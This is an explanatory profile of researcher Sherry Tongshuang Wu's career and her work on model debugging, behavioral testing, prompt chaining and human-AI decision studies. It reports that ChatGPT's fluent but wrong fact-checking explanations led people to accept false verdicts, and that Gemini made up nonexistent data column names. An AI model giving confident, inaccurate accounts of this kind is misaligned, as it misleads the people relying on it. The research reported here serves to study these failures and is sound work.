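# Sherry Tongshuang Wu: career and research, from the University of Washington to Carnegie Mellon

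## Who is Sherry Tongshuang Wu, and what path led to Carnegie Mellon?

Sherry Tongshuang Wu (吴彤霜) is a computer scientist who studies how people test, correct and work with AI systems that make mistakes. She is an assistant professor in the Human-Computer Interaction Institute, part of the Kenneth C. Griffin School of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. According to the university news item *Wu Receives Okawa Research Grant To Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Kohlhaas, 2026), she studies how people can work effectively with imperfect AI, and aims to build tools and evaluation methods that help them make informed decisions and stay in control.

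Wu's research spans human-computer interaction (HCI) and natural language processing (NLP). HCI is the study and design of how people use computer systems, and its main conference is CHI. NLP is the study and development of systems that handle human language, and its main conference is ACL, run by the Association for Computational Linguistics. A language model is a system trained on text to predict and produce language, and a prompt is the written instructions and examples that someone gives it.

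Wu started from a problem with held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on test examples that developers kept out of training. NLP researchers have long ranked their systems by it, but a system can rank high and still be fragile. In her doctoral dissertation, *Interactive AI Model Debugging and Correction*, Wu (2022) gives the example of programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Swapping one word for a synonym can break them.

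### Hong Kong

Wu has a Bachelor of Engineering in computer science and engineering from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), according to the biography in *Interactive AI Model Debugging and Correction* (2022), UChicago CS's announcement of a talk she gave near the end of her doctorate. She first did research in HKUST's VisLab, a data visualization group. In her dissertation's acknowledgments, she thanks Huamin Qu, Weiwei Cui, Conglei Shi and Yingcai Wu for giving her a first chance to try research as an undergraduate.

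Four papers with Qu followed in 2016 and 2017, according to Wu's entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography. Wu was first author of PieceStack, on making stacked graphs easier to understand, and NetworkSeer, on the social networks that form among students in large online courses. Yun Wang led a second paper on stacked graphs, and Qiaomu Shen led NameClarifier, a visual tool for telling apart authors who share a name.

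That last problem affects Wu's own entry. The dblp list includes two works that are almost certainly by other people: a 2015 database of fungal proteins and a 2024 paper on Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, an unusual design for neural networks. Both list a "Sherry Wu" as an author, but they share no other authors with the rest of the list, and their subjects are far from those of her other papers.

### The doctorate and four internships

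Wu moved to the University of Washington in Seattle for her doctorate. Her advisers at its Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering were Jeffrey Heer, known for research on data visualization, and Dan Weld, an AI researcher. She writes that she arrived without a research agenda, that they gave her time to find one, and that she would never have considered a faculty job without their encouragement.

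Wu's first papers with both advisers came out in 2019. One was about the poor choices people can make when they adjust a text classifier by hand. The other presented Errudite, a tool for error analysis, the study of what a model's mistakes have in common and why they occur. Errudite and several of her later tools have interactive visual interfaces that let a person see patterns in data too large to read through, which shows some continuity with her work in Hong Kong.

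Marco Tulio Ribeiro of Microsoft Research was almost a third adviser to Wu, and she calls him one. By the time she finished, they had worked together for three years and on four papers, and he sat on the dissertation's reading committee with Heer and Weld. (Noah Smith and Mari Ostendorf were the other committee members.) Wu recalls that Ribeiro was among the first to see her as "an NLP person with an HCI mindset", while others saw her as an HCI person with an NLP mindset, and that this gave her the confidence to aim for ACL. Her publication record fits his description. Of the six projects in the dissertation's overview that had reached a conference by 2022, four were at ACL and two at CHI. Ribeiro led one of the six, CheckList, a method for testing language systems one ability at a time, and Alexis Ross led another, Tailor, a system for generating and altering text.

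Wu also did four internships during these years, spread over three organizations. The acknowledgments name her mentors and collaborators at each:

- Microsoft Research: Saleema Amershi, Ece Kamar, Bongshin Lee and Ribeiro
- Apple: Chris DuBois, Kayur Patel, Kanit (Ham) Wongsuphasawat, Donghao Ren and Charlie Maalouf
- Google PAIR, the company's People + AI Research group: Carrie Cai and Michael Terry

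Each internship was supposed to last three months but turned into a collaboration of at least eight. Wu says this was partly because she struggled to finish the projects in time and partly because her mentors were generous enough to keep her on the team.

A good part of the doctorate came out of those extra months. Four of the five people from Apple are her co-authors on Tempura (2020), a tool for sorting large collections of user queries into patterns. Cai and Terry are her co-authors on AI Chains (2022), which splits a task into several language model calls so that a person can inspect and edit the steps in between. Tempura and AI Chains make up two of the dissertation's five research chapters. Kamar and Ribeiro worked with her on a 2021 study, led by Gagan Bansal, of whether explanations from an AI help a person and the AI do better as a team. Wu writes that she learned at the companies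 to do research with users in mind and to turn prototypes into tools people can use.

### The job talks and the move to Pittsburgh

By January 2022 Wu was on the academic job market. On 27 January she spoke at the University of Chicago as a joint candidate for computer science, statistics and the university's Data Science Institute. Her talk, *Interactive AI Model Debugging and Correction*, had the same title as her later dissertation. It covered two groups who correct models: experts who analyse a model still in development, and ordinary users who have to cope with one already in service. According to the biography in the announcement, she had published 19 papers at leading venues in NLP, HCI and visualization. Wu also gave a talk with the same title at Princeton. Princeton University's page for it is undated but has the same biography, including the count of 19 papers, so she probably gave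 the two talks within weeks of each other.

The University of Washington's library issued Wu's dissertation on 23 September 2022. In it, Wu argues that accurate models often fail in real use because their makers consider human needs too little during development, and that better tools can let both developers and end users find and fix the failures.

Neither Kohlhaas nor Wu's homepage gives a start date for the Carnegie Mellon post. In November 2022 Wu released a paper with Chenyang Yang, Christian Kästner and other Carnegie Mellon researchers on testing machine learning systems by their capabilities. Amazon Science's *Sherry Tongshuang Wu*, a page for a 2023 research award, lists her at Carnegie Mellon. She probably started in the autumn of 2022, though early 2023 is also possible.

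A December 2025 copy of Wu's homepage gives her title as "Assistant Professor". An April 2026 copy, on an unofficial site, gives it as "Daniel P. Siewiorek Assistant Professor of HCII" (the Human-Computer Interaction Institute). If both copies are accurate, she received the named chair around the start of 2026.

Wu probably holds the Siewiorek professorship, but this rests on her own word, without confirmation from the university. The timing is plausible. Haiyi Zhu, a colleague at Carnegie Mellon, lists the professorship for 2020 to 2025 in her *Curriculum Vitae* (Zhu, 2026), so the chair was free. Zhu was also an assistant professor when her term began, and she received tenure in July 2025. Kohlhaas, writing in November 2026, calls Wu "an assistant professor" and mentions no chair, but this is weak evidence against it because news items often leave such titles out.

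Both homepage copies also list her in the Language Technologies Institute, the school's department for language research, but don't specify whether the appointment is joint or courtesy. Kohlhaas mentions only the Human-Computer Interaction Institute, which is presumably Wu's main department.

### The group and its themes

On her homepage, Wu describes her current goal as practical AI that can help with complex tasks when the users are "not oracle, and not static". In machine learning, an oracle is a source of answers that are always right. Wu's group studies what happens when users don't know what they want, state it incorrectly and change their minds, whereas much research assumes they do none of these things.

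The homepage groups the papers under three themes. The first, real-world AI evaluation, covers ways to measure a system by more than its score on a fixed test. SPHERE (2025), which Qianou Ma and Dora Zhao led together, is a card for documenting how researchers evaluated a system that people use. A 2026 paper in *Nature* on general scales for evaluating AI, led by Lexin Zhou, also belongs to this theme. Wu is the twenty-second of its 26 authors, so the paper is better evidence of whom she collaborates with than of her own group's work.

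The second theme is instruction following. Vijay Viswanathan led work on training language models with instruction checklists, yes-or-no requirements drawn from a user's request. These are unrelated to CheckList. Chenyang Yang led a study of the requirements people leave out of their prompts.

The third is labeled "human scaffolding" on the homepage. In education, scaffolding is temporary support that helps a learner do something they could not yet do alone. The clearest example is Ma's research on teaching people to write better requirements for language models. The same heading covers a study Wu led, with 23 co-authors, on whether language models can take over the jobs of human workers in crowdsourcing, where a large task is split into small pieces for many people.

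That study is an exception in one respect. In the dblp list, which runs to January 2026, it is the only project begun after the doctorate with Wu as first author. In the papers since then she is usually near the end of the author list, where professors in these fields tend to appear when someone else has done most of the work. Four names come up again and again at the front:

| Lead author | Papers led with Wu, 2022–2025 | Senior co-author who recurs |
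|---|---|---|
| Qianou Ma | 6 | Kenneth Koedinger (on 4) |
| Chenyang Yang | 5 | Christian Kästner (on all 5) |
| Vijay Viswanathan | 4 | Graham Neubig (on all 4) |
| Xinran Zhao | 3 | none |

(A preprint and its published version count as one project, and Ma's six include the jointly led SPHERE.) Koedinger, Kästner and Neubig are Carnegie Mellon professors in learning science, software engineering and NLP respectively. Wu probably shares the supervision of Ma, Yang and Viswanathan with them and is Zhao's main adviser, but this is a guess, since an author list does not show who formally advises whom and neither the homepage nor dblp settles it.

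Wu works with other faculty on projects outside these themes. Zhu leads one that trains people who give mental health support by having them practise on simulated patients and get automated feedback. Zhu's CV lists Wu as an investigator on the project's National Institute of Mental Health grant, which is about $1.18 million and runs from August 2024 to May 2028.

### Awards

The 2022 biography mentions a best paper award and an honorable mention without naming either paper. CheckList won the best paper award at ACL in 2020. Ribeiro was its first author and Wu its second, and the other authors were Carlos Guestrin and Sameer Singh. The honorable mention is harder to identify because the biography describes it as a top-three placing, which does not single out any one of her earlier papers.

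Wu received a 2023 Amazon Research Award in the generative AI category for "Generating Deployable Models from Natural Language Instructions through Adaptive Data Curation". The award very likely supported the same line of work as Prompt2Model, a 2023 system whose subtitle is the first half of that title. Viswanathan led Prompt2Model, with Wu and Neubig among the coauthors.

Two papers that Wu co-wrote, both led by others, received distinctions in 2025. *Completion ≠ Collaboration*, led by Shannon Zejiang Shen, is about judging AI agents by how well they work with a person as well as by whether they finish the task. It won best paper at a workshop on responsible foundation models at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The main conference also selected Viswanathan's instruction checklist paper as a spotlight, a label given to a small share of accepted papers.

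Wu's most recent award is the Okawa Research Grant, which Carnegie Mellon announced on 13 November 2026. Wu will use the grant, from the Okawa Foundation for Information and Telecommunications, to study how AI agents can help individuals and teams make complex decisions.

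## What did Wu build as a doctoral student to find and correct model errors?

In her dissertation, Wu distinguishes "accurate models", which rank high on leaderboards, from "successful models", which work for the people who use them. She gives three reasons why a model can be accurate and still fail its users. An accuracy score is too coarse to show where and why a model goes wrong. Experts who look more closely tend to check the cases they already have in mind, so their data and tests miss the cases they haven't thought of. Even a carefully built model makes mistakes after release, and the person who encounters them is usually an end user who can't retrain it.

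To find and correct model errors, Wu and her co-authors built tools that let people sort examples into groups, rewrite them, or split a task into smaller pieces they can check. They built most of these tools between 2019 and 2022. The models they tested are several generations old, so the error rates below don't show how often current systems fail.

### Errudite

When Wu began this work, researchers mostly analyzed errors by hand, reading a sample of a model's mistakes and labeling each with its likely cause. Wu and her co-authors looked at ten such papers and found samples of 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the model's total. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) replaced the hand labels with two kinds of short command: queries that collect every example of a certain kind, and rules that rewrite all of those examples at once.

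Wu explains the method with a model that answers questions about pictures. It gets a question starting "How many people" right but "How many brownish peaks are there?" wrong, and an expert might suspect that the adjective is the problem. With Errudite, the expert writes a query for every question in which an adjective follows "how many". The result includes the questions that the model answered correctly, so the expert can see whether this group really has a high error rate. A rewrite rule then takes the adjective out of every question in the group, and the expert checks whether the model's answers improve. (Deleting "brownish" can also change the right answer, if the picture has peaks of other colors. Rewording the question as "How many peaks are in brown?" avoids this.)

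In a case study with queries like these, Wu compared a newer counting model with an older one. The newer model had improved much more on questions where "how many" was followed directly by a noun than on those where it was followed by an adjective.

The example of BiDAF, a widely cited model that answered questions by picking a phrase out of a passage, shows why it helps to look at correct answers too. Asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, it picked John Debney, who had arranged the theme in 1996, instead of Murray Gold. Four of the ten people in Errudite's user study suspected that BiDAF often made this kind of mistake, choosing a wrong answer of the same type as the right one, such as another person or date. A query found 192 errors that fit this pattern, or 5.7% of the total.

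BiDAF was exactly right on 79% of the questions where the passage contained a possible rival, against 80% for all questions of this type, so rivals barely hurt its accuracy overall. Someone who read only the errors would have missed this. Wu and her co-authors then replaced the wrong answer in those 192 passages with a meaningless "#". BiDAF switched to the right answer in 48% of cases and to a different wrong one in 29%. In the other 23%, it picked the same spot again, even though it now contained the "#". The rival phrase was therefore a plausible cause of only about half the errors that an analyst would have blamed on it.

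The participants in the user study had all built models of this kind, and each spent 90 minutes on the study. One task was to recreate error groups from the original BiDAF paper's analysis of 50 hand-labeled mistakes. One group was for "imprecise answer boundaries", meaning answers that start or stop in slightly the wrong place. Participants rated their confidence that they had matched the published group at 4.8 out of 5 on average, yet their versions covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of BiDAF's errors. One participant allowed the answer to be off by up to two words at each end, while another set a minimum score for overlap with the right answer. This is probably the study's most useful result, because it exposes a problem with published error analyses whether or not anyone adopts Errudite.

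The evidence that Errudite itself helps is weaker, because nobody in the study worked without it. Participants reported about two findings each and gave it 4.9 out of 5 for making findings easier to reach, but they were comparing it with their memory of other methods. They rated the usefulness of the rewrite rules lower, at 3.6 out of 5, and a few worried about unintended side effects of the edits. According to Wu, researchers working on relation extraction and a team at Apple later used Errudite on their own models.

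Errudite also depends on its user to think of a good query. Tempura, Wu's project with Apple, finds groups automatically by replacing words with categories, so that "how rich is Bill Gates" and "how rich is Jeff Bezos" both fall under "how rich is" plus a person.

### CheckList

Ribeiro led the CheckList project, which addresses the same blind spots by suggesting what to test. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) took the idea from behavioral testing in software engineering, which checks what a program does with given inputs without looking at how it works inside. A tester can therefore use CheckList on a company's model without access to its code or training data.

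The tester fills in a grid whose rows are abilities that most language tasks need, such as vocabulary, negation, robustness to typos, recognizing names and understanding the order of events. The columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple examples with known answers. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not change the answer. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that lets the tester predict at least which direction the answer should not move.

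The authors ran such tests on the sentiment analysis services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling. These programs judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The table gives the share of test cases that each service failed:

| Ability and test type | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, minimum functionality | "The food is not poor." should be positive or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
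| Negation, minimum functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." should be positive or neutral | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Names, invariance | Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not change the result | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Vocabulary, directional expectation | Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the result more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

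Each row covers many test cases. A tester writes one sentence with slots for parts such as the negation, the verb and the thing under discussion, and the software fills them with every combination from its word lists. A language model suggests more words for the lists.

The authors chose to print tests with high failure rates, so the table does not show how often the services went wrong in ordinary use. The results are from November 2019, and a repeat in April 2020 gave similar ones. Passing a test also proves little. All three services correctly rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but the authors point out that this does not mean the services are fair.

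The best evidence against relying on held-out accuracy comes from a research model in the same experiment, a version of Google's BERT trained on film reviews. It was 91.5% accurate on held-out reviews that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the time on the sentences that end in "but it wasn't" or something similar. The reviews presumably contained enough other clues that it could often get the answer without handling the negation properly.

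Ribeiro and colleagues also examined whether CheckList would help people who already tested their models carefully. They spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's service, which had its own benchmarks for negation and other problems. The team came up with roughly 30 tests and had time to run about 20, which revealed many bugs it had not known about. The conditions favored CheckList, since the researchers did some of the programming and Ribeiro worked for Microsoft, but the product had already been through many rounds of fixes.

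A more controlled study had 18 people with NLP experience test a model that decides whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing. They had two hours, including instructions, and worked in three groups of six:

| Help given | Tests written | Examples per test | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List of abilities and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

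(The figures are averages per person, and a bug is a problem that the participant rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity. Someone who had written none of the tests rated the problems again and got nearly identical totals.)

Most of the gain seems to come from the list of abilities, which is a page of short descriptions. The templates increased the number of examples about fortyfold but the number of bugs found by less than one per person, too small a difference to mean much with six people per group. The study covered only minimum functionality tests, so it does not show how much the other two types of test add.

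Wu kept working on behavioral testing after the doctorate, starting with the 2022 paper on testing by capabilities.

### Polyjuice

Rewrite rules and templates both take effort to write, and people overlook some cases. A counterfactual is a slightly altered copy of an example, used to see whether the model's answer changes as it should. Given "It is great for kids", most people would think of "It is not great for kids", but fewer would think of "It is great for no one". In *Polyjuice* (2021), Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a language model to write counterfactuals.

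They fine-tuned GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, by training it further on data from 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. Each training example contained, in order, the original sentence, a code for the type of change, the new sentence with blanks where the wording differs, and the words that fill the blanks. The eight codes include ones for negation, deletion, insertion and a change of quantity.

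After this training, a user can enter "It is great for kids", choose the negation code and put a blank before "great", and Polyjuice should fill it with "not". If the user enters only the sentence, Polyjuice picks the code and the blanks. Some combinations of codes and blanks produce nonsense, so a filter removes results that GPT-2 rates as much less probable than the original sentence.

With the negation code, Polyjuice produced a negation for only 47% of prompts, compared with 5% for a version fine-tuned without codes. Crowd workers thought that 76% to 86% of the generated sentences, depending on the dataset, were likely to come from a native speaker.

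To see whether counterfactuals improve a model, Wu and her coauthors trained one sentiment classifier on 6,000 ordinary examples and another on 4,000 ordinary examples plus 2,000 from Polyjuice, labeled by crowd workers. The two did about equally well on held-out examples from the same source (92.9% and 92.7%). With the Polyjuice examples, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 89.7% on film reviews that people had edited to reverse their meaning, and from 88.9% to 90.7% on tweets from one dataset. These gains are modest, but they came on text unlike the training data, where one would hope to see them.

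Generating the counterfactuals also saved time. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, labeling a generated example took about 36 seconds after quality checks, while people in an earlier project needed about two minutes to write one.

The benefit of adding counterfactuals disappeared when their share of the training data was too high, for example when there were as many counterfactuals as original examples. Wu and her coauthors suspect that the data then has a narrower vocabulary or picks up new biases. An appendix to Wu's dissertation reports a similar result. Adding 2,000 counterfactuals helped on one set of tweets regardless of how many ordinary examples went with them, but too many seemed to do harm on Amazon book reviews.

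Polyjuice can also help explain a model's decisions. A common kind of explanation scores each word by how much it influenced the model's answer. Wu and her coauthors used Polyjuice to find cases that contradict these scores, such as when changing a supposedly unimportant word flips the answer. They showed the scores to 13 graduate students, let them try their own variants, and then asked them to predict the model's answers on new ones. On the surprising cases from Polyjuice, the students were wrong 45% of the time, close to guessing. The error rate was high partly because the cases were chosen to be ones where the scores were misleading, but it still shows that the scores and the students' own experiments had left large gaps in their understanding of the model.

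One objection is that Polyjuice's variants do not explain the model under study. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a 2021 survey, points out that Polyjuice writes its sentences without any input from that model, which is used only afterwards, when someone filters the results. The variants can therefore reveal odd behavior, but they can miss weaknesses that Polyjuice does not tend to write about. Wu and her co-authors accept part of this objection, warning that the generator favors some changes over others and that users might rely on it too much.

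*ScatterShot* (2023), still in progress when Wu finished the dissertation, applies a similar idea to prompts by searching a user's data for patterns that the prompt's examples don't yet cover.

### AI Chains and PromptChainer

Those tools are mainly for experts who build or test models. In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) turned to people who have to use a model as it is. They split a task into steps and called this "chaining", because the output of one step becomes the input for the next. The paper appeared at CHI in 2022.

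Its main example is feedback for a presenter called Alex. The feedback is blunt: Alex has too much text on his slides, wanders from topic to topic and does not engage the audience. The user wants a friendly version with suggestions for each problem. When the authors asked for all of this in one prompt, they got an impersonal paragraph that lacked concrete suggestions for some of the problems. The chain uses the same model in three steps:

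1. Split the feedback into a list of separate problems.
2. Suggest improvements for each problem, such as more images for slides with too much text.
3. Combine the problems and suggestions into one friendly paragraph.

The second step runs once per problem, so the suggestions for one don't influence those for another. Between steps, the user can delete a weak suggestion, reword it or add a new one, and the final paragraph will reflect the change. With a single prompt, the user has nothing to edit between the request and the finished text.

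The 20 participants in the user study worked at a large software company. They included designers, linguists and data analysts, but no machine learning experts. Each did one task twice, once with a chain and once with an ordinary text box called Sandbox, in varying order. Half rewrote Alex's feedback, and half made English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Both interfaces ran on LaMDA, a Google language model about the size of GPT-3.

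Two judges who did not know which interface had produced which result preferred the chained version 85% and 80% of the time. Participants also felt more in control with chains (6.2 out of 7, against 4.5 for Sandbox) and found it easier to think the task through (6.0 against 3.6). In the logs, an average of 51% of Sandbox runs were repeats with nothing changed, made in the hope of a better result, compared with 36% with chains. With chains, 77% of edits improved the model's text rather than discarding it, compared with 41% in Sandbox.

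However, nine participants found chains more complex and harder to learn. Four had trouble seeing how changing one step would affect the final result, and three preferred Sandbox for experimenting freely. Participants took slightly longer with chains (14.6 minutes against 12.4), though the difference could be due to chance.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers built the chains for these two tasks in advance. Sandbox also came with ready-made prompts, but a chain contains a good plan for the work too, and some of the improvement may be due to that plan. The study offers some evidence that users can adapt a chain, since 15 of the 20 suggested a change to theirs and 11 got a change of their own to work.

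In *PromptChainer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when people have to build the whole chain. Wu and Ellen Jiang of Google contributed equally. Over three months of trials with engineers and designers, the team found that chains break easily. If someone rewords a prompt and the model starts to return a numbered list instead of a short phrase, the next step may be unable to use it. A poor early result can also spoil everything after it.

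PromptChainer shows the chain as a diagram of connected boxes. Users can test one box alone, run the whole chain and see what each box produced, or pause and correct a result before it moves on. Three designers and a developer at Google each built a working chain with it, with five or six boxes on average. They had prepared their ideas and draft prompts beforehand, and the study did not compare PromptChainer with another tool, so their success is only a sign that the approach is workable.

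One of the designers used chaining for a reason the authors had not expected. This person could have asked directly for summer vacation activities, but built a general idea generator with a separate step to select for summer, to make it easy to swap in another season later. Wu writes in the dissertation that chaining later became an internal tool at Google for prototyping applications.

One of the original arguments for chaining is now weaker. In 2021, Wu, Terry and Cai listed poor multi-step reasoning among the main problems that chains could work around, but current models can handle many steps in a single run. They also argued that chaining lets a person see the work halfway through and correct it, which is still useful with a strong model.

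## Do people decide better with help from an imperfect AI?

A person and an AI have complementary performance when they do better together than either would alone. In most studies, this means higher accuracy. If the pair is less accurate than the AI alone, people could make better decisions by always taking the AI's answer.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) looked at eight experiments in which AI explanations seemed to help people decide, and found none in which the person and the AI together beat the AI alone. Many researchers had expected explanations to help because a person who sees the AI's reasons might notice when they make no sense. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. Explanations had only moved people closer to the 87% they could have reached by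 always agreeing with the AI. Experiments like this are also a poor test of complementary performance, because a much stronger AI leaves few mistakes for a person to catch, and the person may make the same ones.

### An AI no better than its partner

Gagan Bansal and Wu, who contributed equally, and colleagues at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research set up a fairer test. They chose questions on which the AI and an average person scored about the same. In two of the tasks, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. One used 50 beer reviews and the other 50 Amazon book reviews. The AI got 84% right on each, while people in pilot studies got 87% right on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews. The third task was 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%.

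The team recruited 1,626 crowd workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT questions. Some covered only the AI's first choice, some covered its top two, and an "adaptive" version added the second only when the AI was unsure. Workers earned a bonus for getting more than 90% of the reviews right, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

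All the teams achieved complementary performance. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%. Those who also saw an explanation of the AI's first choice got 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. No kind of explanation did significantly better than the confidence score on any task, even when a researcher picked the highlighted phrases by hand.

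Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. For the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's first choice raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the net effect was small. The book reviews were an exception. There, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes. Most of those mistakes were easy for a person to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants learned to distrust the AI. About 30% of the book-review participants said they mostly ignored it, compared with 11% on the LSAT.

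The adaptive version made people agree less often with an unsure AI, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and it did not flag cases where the AI was confident but wrong. Participants liked the hand-picked explanations more. On the beer reviews, 53% found them useful, compared with 38% for the same design with highlights chosen by software. But they made no better decisions with them, so asking users which explanation they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

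Workers in this study also found out after each answer whether they had been right. Few real decisions come with feedback that fast, so people may be slower to notice an unreliable AI outside the experiment.

### Checking facts with ChatGPT

Language models can write explanations in fluent prose, which may be harder to doubt than a few highlighted words. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues, with Wu as third author, tested such explanations on 80 crowd workers. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them false, from a collection people had written to fool others.

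Workers with no help judged 59% of claims correctly. Ten passages from Wikipedia raised this to 73%, and an explanation from ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) raised it to 74%. Reading the explanation took about 1 minute per claim, compared with 2.5 minutes for the passages.

ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same passages and reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The workers' accuracy depended heavily on whether it had:

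| What workers saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

(Workers in the first, second and last groups did not see ChatGPT's verdict. Their rows show how they did on the same claims.)

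When an explanation was wrong, workers accepted it about two-thirds of the time and did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. When they caught a mistake, they most often did so because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave details that confirmed both.

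Workers who read the explanations got 74% right, a little less than the 78% they could have expected from accepting every verdict, so this was not complementary performance.

One of the two remedies Si and colleagues tried was to have ChatGPT argue both that the claim was true and that it was false. This helped a lot when ChatGPT's usual explanation was wrong, but lowered people's accuracy by 14 points when that explanation was right. Weighting the two cases by how often ChatGPT was right gives an overall accuracy of about 69%, worse than with the passages alone.

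The other remedy was to show the passages and the explanation together. The paper concludes that this has no benefit over passages alone, because the differences were not statistically significant. That conclusion is a bit too strong, since the same weighting gives about 77%, the highest of the five, and a study with only 16 people per group could easily have missed a gain of a few points. But workers took 2.7 minutes per claim with both, so the time savings disappeared.

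### What has changed with newer models

The AI in the first study was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and the ChatGPT explanations date from the summer of 2023. Current models make far fewer mistakes on tasks like these, so the error rates above are out of date, and agreeing with the AI every time is a better strategy than it was. But because of this improvement, many people are again working, as in the early experiments, with an AI that is more accurate than they are and whose remaining mistakes are hard to spot.

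Some newer evidence suggests that people's judgments of when an AI has failed differ from the results of automatic tests. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), including Wu, had 451 people play customers of an airline or an online shop and deal with an agent running on GPT-5.2. An automatic check compared the company's database at the end with the expected result. When the agent failed this check, the customers still reported success 70.6% of the time.

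The paper attributes this to the check, which can't recognize a partly finished task or a correct refusal and may reject a valid alternative solution. That probably explains much of it, since others have found errors in the tasks themselves. But a customer who hasn't noticed that the agent changed the wrong flight would also report success, and the 70.6% figure doesn't separate the two cases.

How much people gain from an AI also depends on what they already know. Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2025), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, followed 36 students in a graduate data science course who wrote Python code in Google Colab, an online notebook with a built-in Gemini assistant. In a timed exercise with about 15 minutes per task, technically experienced students did better than novices when working without AI, but the difference was no longer significant with AI. On four later assignments, with two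 weeks for each, everyone could use Gemini, and technical experience again predicted higher grades (p = 0.041). Neither self-rated experience with language models nor communication skills predicted higher grades.

The likely reason is that the experienced students could tell what had gone wrong. Gemini often couldn't see the column names in the data and made some up. One experienced student looked up the real name, "#total_players", and fixed the code. A novice kept telling Gemini not to use columns that don't exist, got the same kind of error and gave up. Both groups used AI in about 36% of their steps, but coding steps with AI succeeded 90% of the time for the experienced students and 79% for the novices. (A language model labeled these steps and was right about 75% of the time when a researcher checked a sample, so the exact percentages are rough.)

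No group did the longer assignments without AI, so the study can't show whether Gemini narrowed or widened the gap there. After a 90-minute demonstration, and with more time for each task, students wrote clearer prompts, a skill that Ma's research on requirements develops further. But they still passed up more than half of their opportunities to have Gemini explain code or critique a result, which suggests that this habit is hard to teach.

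### Judging agents by more than the finished task

In most of these experiments, the person knows what the question is, but people who give an agent a larger job, such as planning a trip, often work out what they want along the way. Shen, Chen and colleagues argue in *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (2025) that the usual tests overlook this because they score only the finished product. This is the paper that won a workshop prize as *Completion ≠ Collaboration* and came out in an ACL volume in July 2026 as *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents*. Wu and David Sontag of MIT jointly advised the project.

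According to the paper, a first request is a poor target because people change their goals as they learn more and often ask for something narrower than they need. For example, a student who asks for help with a homework problem usually also has to pass the exam.

Five case studies illustrate the argument. In one, a data scientist asks an agent to analyze a coffee survey, gets back a full report with hundreds of lines of code, and misses the wrong assumptions in it. In another, a new parent realizes they misjudged how much financial risk they can take, and when they correct this, the agent gives contradictory advice. A mathematics professor got one useful idea from an AI's attempted proofs, but later thought the work would have gone faster without the AI because checking for subtle errors took so long. The case studies don't show how common these problems are.

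To measure collaboration, Shen and colleagues track how the value of the work changes as the user puts in more effort. In their experiment, effort is the number of rounds of interaction and value is the quality of the current draft. They calculate three averages over all tasks:

- Overall utility is the score of the best draft in any round.
- Refinement gain is the best score minus the score of the first draft.
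- Usability drop is the score at the point where an impatient user would quit, after a set number of rounds without progress, minus the score at the end of the full conversation.

Suppose a travel plan's score starts at 0.50, falls to 0.45 and ends at its best value, 0.60. The refinement gain is 0.10. If the user would have quit at 0.45, the usability drop is −0.15.

The experiment used travel planning, with GPT-4o playing a user whose preferences the agent had to discover. Plans stopped improving after about five rounds. The table compares each model working alone with the final result of two collaborative versions, one of which had an extra step for deciding whether to involve the user:

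| Model | Alone | Collaborating | Collaborating, with extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.617 | 0.672 | 0.665 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.572 | 0.441 | 0.637 |
| GPT-4o | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.492 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.482 | 0.496 | 0.498 |

GPT-4o did worse with a user than without one, and Llama barely improved. In the logs, the collaborating agents tended to get stuck in loops. These results don't fit the claim in the paper's discussion that collaboration "consistently outperforms" working alone. The extra step helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet recover but didn't improve Claude 4 Sonnet's final score. It also increased Claude 4 Sonnet's usability drop from about 21% to 35%, so an impatient user of that model would have been better off without the step.

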